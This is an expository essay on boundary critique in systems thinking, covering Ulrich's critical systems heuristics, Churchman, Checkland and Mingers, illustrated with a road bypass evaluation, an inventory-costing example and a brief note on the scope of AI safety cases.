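# Boundary critique: who decides what a system includes, from critical systems heuristics to AI safety cases

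## What is a system boundary, and why would anyone dispute it?

Boundary critique is the practice of making boundary judgments explicit, examining their consequences and debating them. A boundary judgment is a decision, stated or tacit, about which facts, values and people count as relevant to a claim or a design. The practice comes from systems thinking, a loose family of methods for situations in which many things and people affect one another. The best-known form of boundary critique is critical systems heuristics (CSH), a framework that the Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich published in 1983. Ulrich started by observing that every account of a system leaves something out. Somebody chose what to leave out, perhaps without noticing, and that choice can help some people and hurt others.

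### Systems and environments

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering and from operational research, which uses scientific method to help organisations choose among courses of action. *Operational Research* (Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues, 2023) traces that field to British work on early radar during the Second World War. Two early definitions of a system are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. In 1956, Hall and Fagen defined a system as "a set of objects together with relationships between the objects" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *System*). In 1968, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy defined it as "a set of elements in interaction", which SEBoK's *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, part of a reference work for engineers, cites as influential. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that under a similar definition, just about everything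 bigger than an electron is a system.

In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), the American management scientist Russell Ackoff defined a system as a set of interrelated elements, each connected directly or indirectly to every other. Any such set has an unlimited number of properties, but only some are relevant to a given piece of research, and the values of those properties make up the system's state. The environment is everything outside the system whose changes can alter that state. The boundary is the line between system and environment. A second line, which usually gets less attention, separates the environment from everything the researcher has decided to ignore.

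Ackoff gives the example of a house in which three specialists may each see a different system. An architect may treat the building, with its wiring, heating and plumbing, as one large system. A mechanical engineer may take the heating as the system and the house as its environment. A social psychologist may take the family as the system and the house as its environment, and may have no interest in how the heating relates to the wiring.

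Ackoff defines a system's environment as whatever can affect the system, so it can leave out things the system affects. If a factory's smoke makes a neighbour ill, and the neighbour has no way to interfere with the factory, then the neighbour is in neither the system nor its environment. An analyst can always enlarge the system to include the neighbour, but someone has to decide to do so.

Some engineers prefer a physical definition. One definition in *What is a Systems Approach?* makes a system "a bounded region in space-time", which works well enough for a pump, because the pump stops at its casing. If two people disagree about where a physical edge such as a casing or a fence runs, they can go and look. They can't settle a boundary judgment that way, because it is a judgment about what is relevant. A surveyor can locate the edge of a road to the centimetre, but no survey can establish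 whether the takings of a petrol station two miles away belong in an evaluation of that road. People confuse physical edges with judgments about relevance because an edge is a convenient place to stop counting, even though noise and money easily cross it.

### Suboptimization

Operational researchers met this problem in practice early on. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a lecture for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, McKean (1953) used "sub-optimization" for any choice that a lower level of an organisation makes from its own narrow list of options. Such choices are not wrong in themselves, since the top level cannot decide everything, but problems arise when the lower level uses the wrong criterion. A sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense, or a foreman who minimizes rejects, can improve on that measure every month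 while the firm's profits fall. The word now usually means improving a part while worsening the whole.

McKean's running example is a delivery department looking for the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. If it counts only its own costs, it may buy trucks and so raise another department's transport bill. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal. The factory's accounts show the price of the coal but not what the neighbours pay for extra laundry and possibly for doctors.

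Better arithmetic would not have helped. Hitch (1953) warned in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, the paper that McKean was elaborating, that "using the wrong criteria is equivalent to answering the wrong questions". Even efficiency, which sounds like a physical quantity, depends on what somebody decides to value, because it means useful output in relation to input. Energy is conserved, so if all output counted, every steam engine would be 100 per cent efficient, as McKean noted.

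McKean advised researchers to use the criterion that top executives would choose if they had time to look at the problem. This is sensible advice inside a firm, which has top executives and more or less has a purpose. It helps less with the laundry, because once costs fall outside the firm, there may be no higher level whose criterion everyone accepts, and the question of what counts as "the whole" is open again.

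### One bypass, several verdicts

Haydon Bridge is a village of about 2,000 people in the north of England. The A69, the main road between Newcastle and Carlisle, ran through the middle of it until a bypass opened to the south in March 2009. Five years later the national roads body had the results evaluated, and we can use the figures in Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation A69 Haydon Bridge Bypass* (2015) to judge the same road several times.

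The bypass saves drivers between 22 and 45 seconds a trip. The evaluators valued that time, over sixty years, at £21.9 million, against a cost of £31.3 million. Judged on everyday journey times alone, the road was a mistake, because each pound spent returns about 70 pence. The official ratio of benefit to cost is higher, at 1.2, because it also counts £16.4 million, nearly all of it for delays that drivers should avoid during future roadworks, when the old road can serve as a diversion. The evaluators took that sum from the original forecast because checking it was outside their programme. Including it turns a loss into what the transport ministry classes as low value for money, but both calculations still judge the road from the drivers' point of view.

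Judged by noise and air quality in the village as a whole, the bypass is a success. It has taken about 12,000 vehicles a day off the village street, leaving about 3,000. The evaluators judged noise and air quality along the old road to be better than the planners had expected, though they inferred this from traffic counts and took no new readings. The planners had forecast that the number of people annoyed by traffic noise would fall from 284 to 182, and that air quality would improve at 559 properties and worsen at 7. They also expected traffic noise to increase at about 54 properties. None of this is counted in the 1.2, which excludes effects without a price.

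That leaves trade. The original appraisal ruled wider economic effects "not applicable", on the ground that Haydon Bridge was not within a Regeneration Area. The evaluators kept the resulting score of "neutral", reasoning that a local scheme was unlikely to have such effects. A shopkeeper on the old road might not accept an administrative map as a reason for leaving out the till. (The parish council, for what it is worth, thought that the village had regenerated itself since the opening.)

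In *Economic Evaluation of Town Bypasses*, Parolin (2012) revisited three places on the Hume Highway in New South Wales sixteen years after an earlier study. Before Yass was bypassed, 2,395 through vehicles a day stopped in the town. The number fell to 1,188 after the bypass opened, then rose to 2,929 by 2011. An evaluator who stopped at the lower figure would find that Yass had lost half its passing custom, while one who waited until 2011 would find a gain of 22 per cent. In Goulburn, 2,272 vehicles a day stopped in 2011, still 38 per cent below the count before its bypass. The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as the town. Nearly two-thirds of the light vehicles that stop at Goulburn do so at a service centre off the highway interchange, so the town's takings could recover while the main street's did not.

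People can reach any of these verdicts from the same accurate measurements of seconds, vehicles and pounds, depending on what they choose to include in the sum. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the Haydon Bridge bypass was worth building even if neither had made an error in their figures.

An agency can also change a system's boundary on purpose. Transport Infrastructure Ireland, the national roads agency, wanted its studies of bypassed towns to go beyond its ordinary project reviews, which cover safety, economic and environmental objectives. *Evaluating the impacts of national road town bypasses* (2023) lists surveys of residents, visitors and businesses among the new sources. The resulting study of Macroom, County Cork, found improvements in noise, traffic, footfall and local business. According to the Irish Examiner's *Macroom bypass reduces traffic and pollution in town*,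 it also found that more people were now driving into the town, which measuring only the time saved on the bypass would have missed.

### Claims, and the people they leave out

Ulrich's terms describe what happened at Haydon Bridge. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, call any problem definition, proposal or evaluation a claim, because whoever puts it forward implies that it is relevant and valid. "The bypass is low value for money" is a claim. Selectivity is considering only part of what could matter. Partiality is the advantage some parties gain over others when people act on a selective claim. Ulrich, in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, uses the word "partial" for both, which is easy to misread. The ratio of 1.2 was already selective when the evaluators calculated it. Partiality would follow if a ministry used the ratio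 to refuse a bypass to the next village along, because that would disadvantage the people living on the village's main street.

Ulrich and Reynolds state flatly that selectivity is unavoidable. If so, the complaint "you have left something out" is always true but of little use by itself. A critic also has to show whom the omission affects and how.

The involved help to shape a design as beneficiaries, decision-makers or experts. The affected bear its consequences without taking part in it, and Ackoff's one-way definition of the environment can leave them out. At Haydon Bridge, the drivers, the roads body and its consultants are clearly among the involved. The villagers are harder to place. Relieving them of traffic was one of the scheme's objectives, so most of them were intended beneficiaries, but the households due for more noise were not. The scheme went through a public consultation in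 2003 and a public inquiry in 2006. People dispute questions such as whether a chance to speak at these events counts as taking part in the design, and Ulrich wrote twelve boundary questions to help them do so.

### Four authors and three waves

The American philosopher C. West Churchman (1913–2004) came first, urging inquirers in *The Systems Approach* (1968) and later books to keep "sweeping in" more of the world. In Britain, during the 1970s, Peter Checkland developed soft systems methodology (SSM), which explores a messy situation by comparing it with several models, each built on one worldview. Ulrich drew heavily on Churchman and began work on critical systems heuristics (CSH) in the late 1970s. *Introducing Systems Approaches* (Reynolds and Holwell, 2020) gives the dates for both methods. From the early 1990s, the British systems scientist Gerald Midgley added a theory of marginalization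 to explain why some people and issues get stuck between a narrower boundary and a wider one.

Midgley also sorted this history into three waves. In the first, from the 1950s, analysts mostly treated systems as real things that an expert could model and improve. McKean's delivery department belongs to this wave. In the second, which gathered strength in the 1970s, analysts treated systems as ways of looking at a situation and relied on debate among people who look at it differently. Reynolds and Holwell describe much the same contrast as one between "hard" and "soft" systems thinking. Writers of the third wave, Ulrich and Midgley among them, worried that the quality of a debate depends on who is included, and asked how power affects it.

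Some systems thinkers don't fit neatly into these waves. Midgley puts Churchman in the second wave, but according to Ulrich and Reynolds, Churchman preferred to think of systems as real-world entities. Ackoff called concrete systems both objective and subjective in a single sentence.

### Safety cases

The same dispute now arises in artificial intelligence, over safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. The scope statement of a safety case sets its assurance boundary, which defines the components, uses and stages of the system's life that the argument covers, as well as which harms it considers and to whom. A safety case for a lorry, for example, might cover the brakes thoroughly but leave out the exhaust.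 AI developers now publish arguments of this kind about their models, and a reader who accepts every test result in one of them can still question where its boundary was drawn.

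## How far should an inquiry reach before it stops?

McKean's delivery department went wrong by counting only its own costs. The obvious remedy is to count more, and C. West Churchman took this about as far as anyone has. In *On Inquiring Systems* (1962), he explored the principle that nobody can properly design a part of a system before estimating what the whole should be like. He developed the idea in *The Systems Approach* (1968), *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) and *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979). In Churchman's view, we can call a change an improvement only after judging it against the whole relevant system, so he urged inquirers to keep sweeping in more of the world.

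### When a part can stand alone

A narrow inquiry does no harm if the best state of the part under study does not depend on the state of the other parts. Churchman called such a part separable. Two men digging a trench are nearly separable, because what each man digs adds to the total. A system with two variables x and y is separable if its effectiveness T(x, y) can be written as A(x) + B(y). The best choice of x is then the same whatever the value of y. Churchman listed purchasing, scheduling, labour, inspection and distribution among the parts of a factory, but knew of no factory in which any of these was separable.

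Purchasing was his main example, and some invented figures show the difficulty. A firm uses D = 1,200 units of a component each year. Each order costs K = 100 in paperwork and delivery, whatever its size, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs h. Large orders save paperwork but fill the storeroom. If every order brings Q units and the stock runs down steadily, the firm places D/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 units on average, so its yearly cost is

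C(Q) = KD/Q + hQ/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest order size, Q = √(2KD/h). Textbooks such as *Inventory Management* call this the economic order quantity.

The buyer still has to find h. Suppose that a unit costs 50 and that the only cost of keeping it is the money it ties up. If the buyer puts the cost of that money at 5 per cent, then h = 2.5 and Q is about 310, so the buyer orders roughly every three months. But if the firm could instead put the money into a machine that earns 20 per cent, then h = 10 and Q is about 155, and the time between orders falls to just under seven weeks.

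Moving from 310 to 155 frees about 3,875 of capital and adds about 387 a year in ordering costs. At 5 per cent, the freed capital is worth 194 a year, so the change loses money, but at 20 per cent it is worth 775, so the change saves money. Both calculations are correct, and which answer is "optimal" depends on whether the boundary of the costing includes the firm's other uses for its money. Costella, in a thesis on inventory models, reported general agreement that interest on stock is a relevant cost but a dispute over which rate to use, which is partly a dispute about boundaries.

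The other letters in the formula raise the same problem. Churchman pointed out that demand depends on what the sales or production department does, and that the cost of an order depends on how the order department works. A purchasing policy is optimal only if everybody else's policies are optimal too.

Churchman argued that judging whether a part is working properly may require looking at the whole. He was answering the suggestion that managers can treat the parts as separate until something goes wrong. He took it seriously because factories already run quality control that way, with inspectors who chart each process and step in when it drifts. The buyer who orders 310 units illustrates his objection. On the buyer's own books, ordering and holding cost about 775 a year, the lowest figure possible at 5 per cent, so nothing there would prompt a review. But if the firm could earn 20 per cent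 elsewhere, it is losing about 388 a year.

### What counts as the whole?

If parts need a whole, someone has to define it. Churchman reserved the word "system" for things with a purpose, which he admitted would exclude the solar system as modern science describes it. His 1971 book set out nine conditions for being a system, and the purchasing example can satisfy all of them.

| Churchman's condition | In the purchasing example |
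|---|---|
| It has a purpose | Keeping the factory supplied |
| It has a measure of performance | The yearly cost of ordering and holding stock |
| It has a client, whose interests set the standard for that measure | The firm's owners |
| It has components with purposes of their own, which contribute to performance | Ordering and storage |
| It has an environment, which also affects performance | Customers' demand, suppliers' prices, the cost of capital |
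| A decision-maker has resources with which to change the components | The purchasing manager |
| A designer has ideas that can influence the decision-maker | The analyst who supplies the formula |
| The designer intends to maximize the system's value to the client | The analyst wants the owners to gain, whatever this does to the purchasing department's figures |
| Something guarantees that the designer can achieve this in the end | Reliable figures, and staff who will act on them |

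The conditions show where an analyst could move the boundary. The buyer who uses 5 per cent has treated the cost of capital as part of the environment and stopped asking about it. An analyst who treats investment policy as a component of the system gets a different order size. Changing who counts as a client moves the boundary further. Smaller orders mean more deliveries, and the lorries pass people's homes. If each delivery costs the neighbours 50 in noise and fumes, and the neighbours count as clients, the true cost of an order is 150. With h = 10, the best order size then rises from 155 to about 190.

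So far, widening the system has changed only a number, but it can also change the purpose. Churchman imagined an engineer whose ideal missile perfectly destroys an enemy stronghold. Somebody designing the larger system around the missile might conclude that the ideal missile is one that perfectly prevents destruction. The engineer would then have done excellent work toward the wrong purpose. In a passage from the 1971 book, reproduced in *TB871*, a house designer accepts that the city may be a larger system but regards it as some other designer's concern. Most of us usually work this way, but Churchman objects that there may be no other designer.

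### Singer's restless inquirer

Jose (2024) notes in *Cybernetics of the Systems Approach* that Churchman credited the idea of sweeping in to his teacher E. A. Singer. Singer had studied under the philosopher William James at Harvard. According to the biography in *charles west churchman* (2009), he taught Churchman at the University of Pennsylvania, where Churchman took three philosophy degrees in the 1930s.

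Churchman explained Singer's view by comparing two imaginary observers. One follows John Locke, the seventeenth-century empiricist, and stops once it has established an objective observation. Singer's observer treats agreement as a sign that the question was too easy. If everybody agrees that a thing is green, it asks whether the thing is light, plain or dark green, and keeps refining the question until people disagree. It then tries to explain the disagreement, first by adjusting the reports to standard conditions, then by testing statistically whether the remaining differences could be random.

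Making these adjustments requires knowledge from other fields. If people saw a colour under different lamps, the inquirer needs some optics, and if their eyes differ, some physiology. Each success leads to a finer question, so the process has no last step. In Churchman's account, a perfectly correct observation is a limit that Singer's inquirer needs in order to work but can never reach.

In *On Large Models of Systems*, Churchman (1966) called the belief that one enormous model of everything was possible "dangerously wrong, pigheadedly wrong". The problem is circular. An analyst who wants to know what an activity costs can look up its past cost in the accounts, but the managers may have run it badly. To find out what it would cost if they ran it well, the analyst has to know how it should fit with the firm's other activities, and that requires a model of the whole. But the analyst needs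 the cost to build that model.

Churchman had little patience with practical people's advice to start with whatever is feasible and learn from mistakes. Doing nothing is often feasible in the mathematical sense, but nobody recommends it on those grounds. Practical people usually call a plan feasible when others will accept it, so they are relying on a theory of politics they haven't examined.

Churchman proposed an argument between models. On the Vietnam War, he suggested that one model builder should interpret all the data as showing that American policy was right, and another should interpret all of it as showing that the policy was wrong. Listeners would then decide which model to accept, if either. He complained that teams of operational researchers argue fiercely among themselves and then hide the argument when they brief the client. He also borrowed Singer's standard that inquirers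 have done their best once they have exposed their ideas to the most severe test they can imagine. This is a kind of stopping rule, though a person with little imagination could satisfy it quickly.

### The enemies

By 1979 Churchman had extended the nine conditions to twelve planning categories. The first nine are client, purpose and measure of performance; decision-maker, components and environment; planner, implementation and guarantor. The three additions are systems philosophers, the enemies of the systems approach, and significance. Ulrich and Reynolds explain that these three concern the point of taking a systems approach at all.

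Churchman named politics, morality, religion and aesthetics as enemies of the systems approach because people who think in these ways do not start from the whole. Some opponents of the Haydon Bridge bypass might have organised against the extra noise at their own houses, without any view on what was best for the road network. Others might have held that taking a family's land is wrong whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. A congregation might have refused to move a graveyard, and a walker might have hated what the road did to the valley. None of these people would have been attempting systems analysis, so their objections would not have been mistakes in it.

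Putting a price on each objection and adding it to the model, as an analyst will be tempted to do, would sweep in the objection but lose the disagreement behind it, since the walker never agreed that the valley had a price. Churchman wanted planners to know their enemies, and even love them, while keeping the contradiction alive. Otherwise we are "overwhelmed by the consistent", a phrase Ulrich and Reynolds quote from the 1968 book. In *Systemic Intervention*, Midgley (2000) describes how this serves as a check. Planners should seek out the strongest enemies of their ideas, argue with them, and go ahead only if the planners' own arguments survive.

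A weak point of the check is that somebody must judge whether the arguments have survived. Churchman wanted wide participation, and Midgley stresses that Churchman's approach does not treat experts as the only source of relevant knowledge. But Churchman mainly addressed professionals and held them morally responsible for their decisions. A conscientious planner could therefore listen carefully to a householder who opposed a road, judge the objection inadequate, and still build the road.

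### Every stopping point costs somebody something

Churchman therefore saw setting a boundary as an ethical act. As Midgley explains it, what looks like an improvement inside a narrow boundary may not look like one inside a wider boundary, so the most inclusive definition of improvement is also the most ethical. If that is right, an inquiry is open to moral criticism wherever it stops. If it stops at the purchasing department, the firm loses money, and if it stops at the firm, the neighbours have to put up with the lorries. An inquiry that includes the neighbours but goes no further still leaves out the people who make the component.

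But an inquiry that never stops does not help the neighbours either, because the firm keeps ordering 310 units while the analyst traces the component back to the mine.

Economists' rule for such cases is to stop when further inquiry would cost more than it could save. For the firm, the wrong order size costs 388 a year, so a study costing several thousand is hard to justify. But to calculate the 388, the buyer must first ask what the firm could earn on its money, which means looking outside the purchasing department. The figure also leaves out any effect on the neighbours. Anyone who applies the rule has to estimate what lies beyond the boundary to decide whether to look there, which is Churchman's circle again. The rule works well when we have a fair idea of what we are missing, but Churchman was worried about the cases where we don't.

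### Ulrich's break with Churchman

According to Midgley, Werner Ulrich agreed with Churchman that sweeping in as much as possible is sound in theory, but pointed out that the need to act will always cut the process short. Ulrich went further in *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective*, where he called the quest for comprehensiveness a necessary idea that nobody can realize and warned that people who think they have realized it end up with "a false pretension to superior knowledge". An analyst who has swept in a great deal may be harder to challenge than one who has obviously swept in very little.

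This criticism applies less to Churchman, who thought that nobody would ever prove a hypothesis about the whole system, than to people who use his language to sell their models. Ulrich drew part of the case from Churchman's own work. The ninth condition requires a guarantee that the designer can succeed. In *Critically Systemic Discourse*, Ulrich (2001) cited the 1971 book's analysis to support his conclusion that no information system can guarantee its own results. Sweeping in more considerations would not supply that guarantee.

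Ulrich therefore asked how people can justify the boundaries they use. *Churchman's 'process of unfolding'* (1988) offered a simple framework for applying unfolding, one of Churchman's lesser-known ideas, to policy analysis and programme evaluation. Unfolding roughly means exposing what a plan takes for granted. Ulrich's larger answer, critical systems heuristics, replaced Churchman's last three categories with questions about the people a plan affects. On this view, an analyst doesn't have to include everything but must disclose what the analysis leaves out, so that others can dispute it.

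Midgley reports Ulrich's argument that the method needs both critical questioning and systems thinking. Everything has some further context, so critical questioning expands until it loses its meaning unless it has boundaries. Without that questioning, people who use systems thinking treat their boundaries as absolute.

### Does openness answer Churchman?

Suppose the buyer writes at the top of the purchasing memo, "Holding cost assumes 5 per cent interest. Other uses of the firm's money were not considered." A finance director who reads this knows at once what to challenge, and the correction might take one telephone call. Catching errors this way takes far less work than sweeping in, because nobody has to model the whole firm.

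Suppose the finance director reads the memo and lets it through without objecting. Everyone with a say has now seen the boundary and accepted it, but the firm still loses 388 a year. Churchman asked whether ordering 310 units is an improvement, and the meeting's approval doesn't change the answer.

Openness about boundaries changes the question, as Ulrich more or less acknowledges. Ulrich (2022) describes the choice of which boundary to act on as "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity", to be settled by democratic processes once everyone can see how selective the competing claims are. Churchman asked whether a plan makes things better, whereas Ulrich asks whether people may fairly act on it, knowing what it leaves out. I don't think this is an evasion, because if nobody can know the whole system, nobody can fully answer Churchman's question either. But people can still be wrong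 about the effects of a decision they reached fairly.

Openness also depends on some sweeping in, because buyers can declare only the omissions they have noticed. A buyer who had never wondered what else the firm could do with its money would write "holding cost: 2.5" in good faith, and the finance director would see nothing to object to. Ulrich can give up Churchman's goal of taking in the whole system, but his approach still requires people to look beyond the boundaries they draw.

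The neighbours are in a worse position than the finance director because nobody sends them purchasing memos. If they never see the declared boundary, it protects them no better than a hidden one. Deciding who should see it is another boundary judgment, and critics argue that this leads to a regress. The neighbours would need a copy of the memo, an idea of what to ask about it, and some way to make the firm reply.

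## Do systems exist in the world or only in our descriptions of it?

The firm that orders 310 units at a time loses 388 a year whether or not anybody at its meetings has noticed. Churchman could say that the buyer got the system wrong, because the real system included the firm's other uses for its money. He preferred to think of systems as things in the world, though his realism was unusual. His nine conditions include a client and a designer, so nobody could identify one of his systems without asking what people wanted from it. Checkland and Ulrich could not so easily say that the buyer was wrong, because they treat a system as a way of thinking about a situation. If they are right, two people who draw different boundaries may simply have described the world differently, and it is unclear how either could be mistaken.

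### Concorde as a system

Checkland started with a different view. Checkland (2000) recalls in *Soft Systems Methodology* that when researchers at Lancaster University began working with outside organisations in 1969, they assumed that a firm is a system containing smaller systems for production, marketing, finance and so on. They hoped to learn how each kind of system works and then engineer better ones.

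A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked Checkland and a colleague how to improve the Concorde project. Following the usual practice in systems engineering, they asked what the system was and what its objectives were. They settled on "a system to carry out the project" and took for granted that it was an engineering project. But the project had begun while President de Gaulle was vetoing Britain's entry into the Common Market, and he had made the aircraft a test of British sincerity. Checkland later thought that a model of Concorde as a political project might have been at least as useful.

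The Treaty of Rome gave Europe's Common Agricultural Policy three equally important objectives: to raise productivity, protect farming jobs and serve consumers. As Checkland points out, progress on any of these comes at the expense of the other two, so an engineer who asks what the policy is for gets no usable answer.

Experiences like these led to the distinction between hard and soft systems thinking. In hard systems thinking, "system" is a label for something in the world that may work badly and that people can engineer to work better. In soft systems thinking, the world is complex and mysterious, but people can organise their inquiry into it as a system. Checkland accepts, as a rough guide to use, the common view that hard methods suit well-defined technical problems and soft methods suit messy human ones, but he rejects it as the definition. By his definition, an engineer who treats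 "system" as one way of looking at a pump is doing soft systems thinking.

Checkland took the strictest position in 1983, in a passage quoted in Mingers's *The Contribution of Systemic Thought to Critical Realism* (2011). He argued that we have no access to what the world is, only to descriptions of it, so we should never say of anything "It is a system", only "It may be described as a system".

This explains why Checkland's models are epistemological devices, or tools for finding things out. One of his alternatives for Concorde was "a system to sustain a European precision engineering industry". Perhaps nobody at the corporation was running such a system. A model of it would set out what people would have to do to serve that purpose, and an analyst could then ask whether anyone was doing it and whether anyone should. Any mismatch between the model and the project is something to discuss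 and does not refute the model.

The word "system" caused confusion because people talk every day about the legal system or the transport system as if these were objects. Checkland had also written in 1972 of "soft systems" as things in the world. According to the Systems Thinking Alliance, he replaced "system" with "holon" to avoid this confusion. "Holon" would name the abstract notion of a whole, leaving "system" to everyday speech. Checkland's *The case for "holon"* cites Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), where the word means something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole.

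The new word "holon" did not preserve the distinction for long. Gitau, Gitau and Waltner-Toews, writing about farming in tropical highlands, describe hard methods as dealing with situations where the holon corresponds to something real, and soft methods as dealing with situations where it may not. In this usage, some holons exist in the world, and the difference between hard and soft again lies in the situation being studied.

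### Is "the situation" any firmer?

In SSM, people compare their models with the situation that troubles them. Ulrich thought that this left the situation itself unexamined. Someone who offers the seemingly plain description "There is too much traffic in Haydon Bridge" has already picked out the village street rather than the journey from Newcastle to Carlisle. Ulrich and Reynolds repeat the writer Alfred Korzybski's warning not to confuse the map with the territory, and add that our perception of the territory is a kind of map too.

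They use three terms for the ways we represent things. A map, such as a road map or a traffic count, stays fairly close to how things are. A design describes how things might or ought to be. The plan for a bypass is a design, and it implies a criticism of the existing road. "Model" is the general word for maps, designs and perhaps the methods people use to make them, so CSH is itself a model. On this view, a "situation" is a description close to ordinary perception and a "system" is a more deliberate one, and they differ only in degree.

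Nobody can therefore validate a model by comparing it with the situation. Someone who noticed only the vehicles when describing the village will find that a model containing only vehicles fits the village very well. People can instead compare one description with another and ask which judgments explain the difference.

Checkland's practice was closer to this than the contrast suggests. He meant his models to raise questions about a situation and never claimed they matched it. When his team studied a health authority and one of its hospitals, they drew a picture of the relationship so tangled that people called it "the briar patch". They took it to a second set of interviews and asked what they had got wrong. In Ulrich's terms, they were checking their map against other people's maps.

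Neither man denied that there is a real world. Ulrich and Reynolds hold that no method can reveal it "in a secure and definitive way", but this still leaves room to argue about who has described it better. It is hard to say what "better" means, though, if every standard for comparing descriptions is itself another description.

### The world does not read the drawing

An engineer will find some of this exasperating, because a pipe leaks whether or not the drawing shows the leak, and the floor is still wet if we call it part of the environment rather than the system.

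The systems scholar John Mingers used critical realism, a school associated with the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar, to turn this complaint into a philosophical position. Critical realists hold that the world contains structures and mechanisms that act whether or not anybody knows about them, while our knowledge of them is a human product and may be wrong. Mingers accepts that the observer chooses a system's components, timescale and boundary. But he points out that the observer can choose badly, and will discover this when the system fails to behave as expected.

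Mingers (2014) begins with simple cases in *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*: a fence keeps in sheep but not insects, and human skin blocks light but not X-rays. Nearly everything has several boundaries, each of which stops some things and not others. People choose which boundaries to attend to, but their choice doesn't change what each boundary stops.

Feedback gives the realist a stronger case than leaks do, because leaving out part of a loop can reverse a prediction. James Watt's governor has two heavy balls connected to the axle of a steam engine. When the axle speeds up, the balls swing outward and reduce the steam supply, so the engine slows again. An analyst who leaves the governor out of the model will predict that the engine races when its load falls, and anyone who observes the engine can see that this prediction is wrong.

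Mingers also gives a social example, which is more relevant because Checkland's doubts were mainly about human affairs. Two similar universities compete for good students. One gains a slightly better reputation and attracts better students, which improves its reputation further, while the other declines. Someone who studied only the declining university might blame its staff. They would be mistaken about the cause, and replacing the staff might change very little.

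Mingers counts something as a natural whole if it has properties that belong only to the whole, and if its parts and their relations are needed to produce those properties. Many physical things meet this test. But he concedes that wholes are less distinct in social and economic life, where identifying a system depends much more on the observer's choices. Most disputes in boundary critique are about cases of this kind.

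### What constructivists can say back

Constructivists hold that people construct the systems they claim to find. They can accept that water leaves the pipe and the floor gets wet, but say that the word "system" adds nothing to these facts except somebody's interest in them. Stafford Beer, who applied the study of feedback and control to management, supports their view, and Mingers quotes him. Beer held that we pick out some relations from an infinite number because they make sense to us, so two people may disagree about whether a system exists.

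The biologist Humberto Maturana went further, concluding from his work on the vision of frogs and pigeons that each of us constructs the world we experience. As Mingers describes it, that work found no one-to-one match between what was in front of the animal and the activity of its neurons. But Maturana could find a mismatch only by knowing what was in front of the animal, so the finding supports constructivism less than it seems to.

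Georgiou (2000), in *The Ontological Constitution of Bounding-Judging*, approaches the question through phenomenology, the study of how things appear to consciousness, and draws on Edmund Husserl, Jean-Paul Sartre and the biologist von Bertalanffy. He argues that to be conscious is to be conscious of something, and that attending to one thing separates it from everything else, which he calls bounding. Because attention alone would be chaotic, the mind also brings a rough working theory of what it is attending to, which he calls judging. Georgiou joins the two as "bounding-judging" and calls the activity ontological because it belongs to what a conscious being is. If he is right, nobody could stop drawing boundaries, in systems analysis or anywhere else.

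According to Georgiou, the knowledge we get this way is orientation, which is good enough to guide us but never complete. We reinforce a working theory whenever it helps us get along, and we can develop it further when something defies our expectations. Critique applies here because people can do either critically or without thinking.

Georgiou rejects objective knowledge, but his account still depends on a world where expectations can turn out wrong. By his description, von Bertalanffy thought that reality has its own order and that our categories need to share only enough of its structure for us to act. Mingers could accept most of this view.

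### Adding causes to Ulrich's framework

In *Introducing Critical Systems Heuristics 2.0*, Goede and Goede (2025) try to bring critical realism into boundary critique. They began with badly designed information systems, which force employees to find workarounds to do their jobs. These workarounds weaken the organisation's governance.

Suppose a hospital's software won't save a record until every field is filled in. A clerk with a queue at the desk types "999" wherever an answer is missing. Managers see bad data and add more compulsory fields, so the clerk types "999" more often. Asking who controls the software and whom it affects might well bring the clerk into the discussion, but it would not necessarily reveal this feedback loop.

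Goede and Goede read CSH as traditionally considering two boundaries, one between the resources a decision-maker controls and the environment, and one between the involved and the affected. They propose a third, concerning possible causal structures and feedback loops in the organisation, to help people better understand a system's unintended consequences. Roelien Goede is also extending the framework to organisations' traditions and internal policies, according to *Mini Symposium 2025 Oct 30* (ISSS, 2025), a page for a talk to the International Society for the Systems Sciences.

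A diagram of the loop can be tested, even if it is, as Ulrich could reply, one more map. If the managers remove half of the compulsory fields and the number of 999s does not fall, the diagram was probably wrong.

This check may not depend on critical realism, since the hospital could count its 999s without any knowledge of Bhaskar's philosophy. In *Rethinking Observability Beyond Critical Realism*, Lanamäki (2025) argues that observation needs no philosophical foundation and works best with instruments, experiments and an admission that most of what we know comes from testimony.

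### Can a boundary be wrong?

*What is a Systems Approach?* says that a systems approach gives one perspective on the world. It holds that people can use this approach without claiming that the world is made up of systems, but that not all views are equally valid. A more definite version of this position would be that causal facts can show a boundary to be inadequate for a stated purpose, but cannot determine what that purpose should be.

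We can test this with a rented room when it is 0°C outside. For each degree the room is warmer than the street, it loses 150 watts with the window shut and 200 watts with it open. In a steady state, the heat going in equals the heat going out, so a heater supplying P watts warms the room to P/150°C with the window shut and P/200°C with it open. The heater either runs constantly at 3,000 watts or has a thermostat set to 20°C and more than enough power to hold that temperature with the window open or shut.

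| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3,000 watts | 20°C, 72 kWh a day | 15°C, 72 kWh a day |
| Thermostat at 20°C | 20°C, 72 kWh a day | 20°C, 96 kWh a day |

Suppose an analyst draws the boundary around the heater and the walls and leaves out the window. If the heater runs at constant power, this boundary works for the landlord, who pays for the electricity and wants to forecast the bill, but it misleads the tenant, who wants to know how warm the room will be. If a thermostat controls the heater, the boundary works for the tenant but misleads the landlord. Which of them it misleads depends on their purposes and on how the heater works, not on anyone's worldview.

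A constructivist could rightly object that a thermometer reading is also a description, since somebody chose where to hang the thermometer, but that person didn't choose the number it shows. A stronger objection is that a reading of 15 doesn't prove the boundary is wrong, because the heater might be broken. The analyst would have to shut the window and see whether the room warms up. Facts can therefore count against a boundary, but usually only after somebody suspects that something outside it matters.

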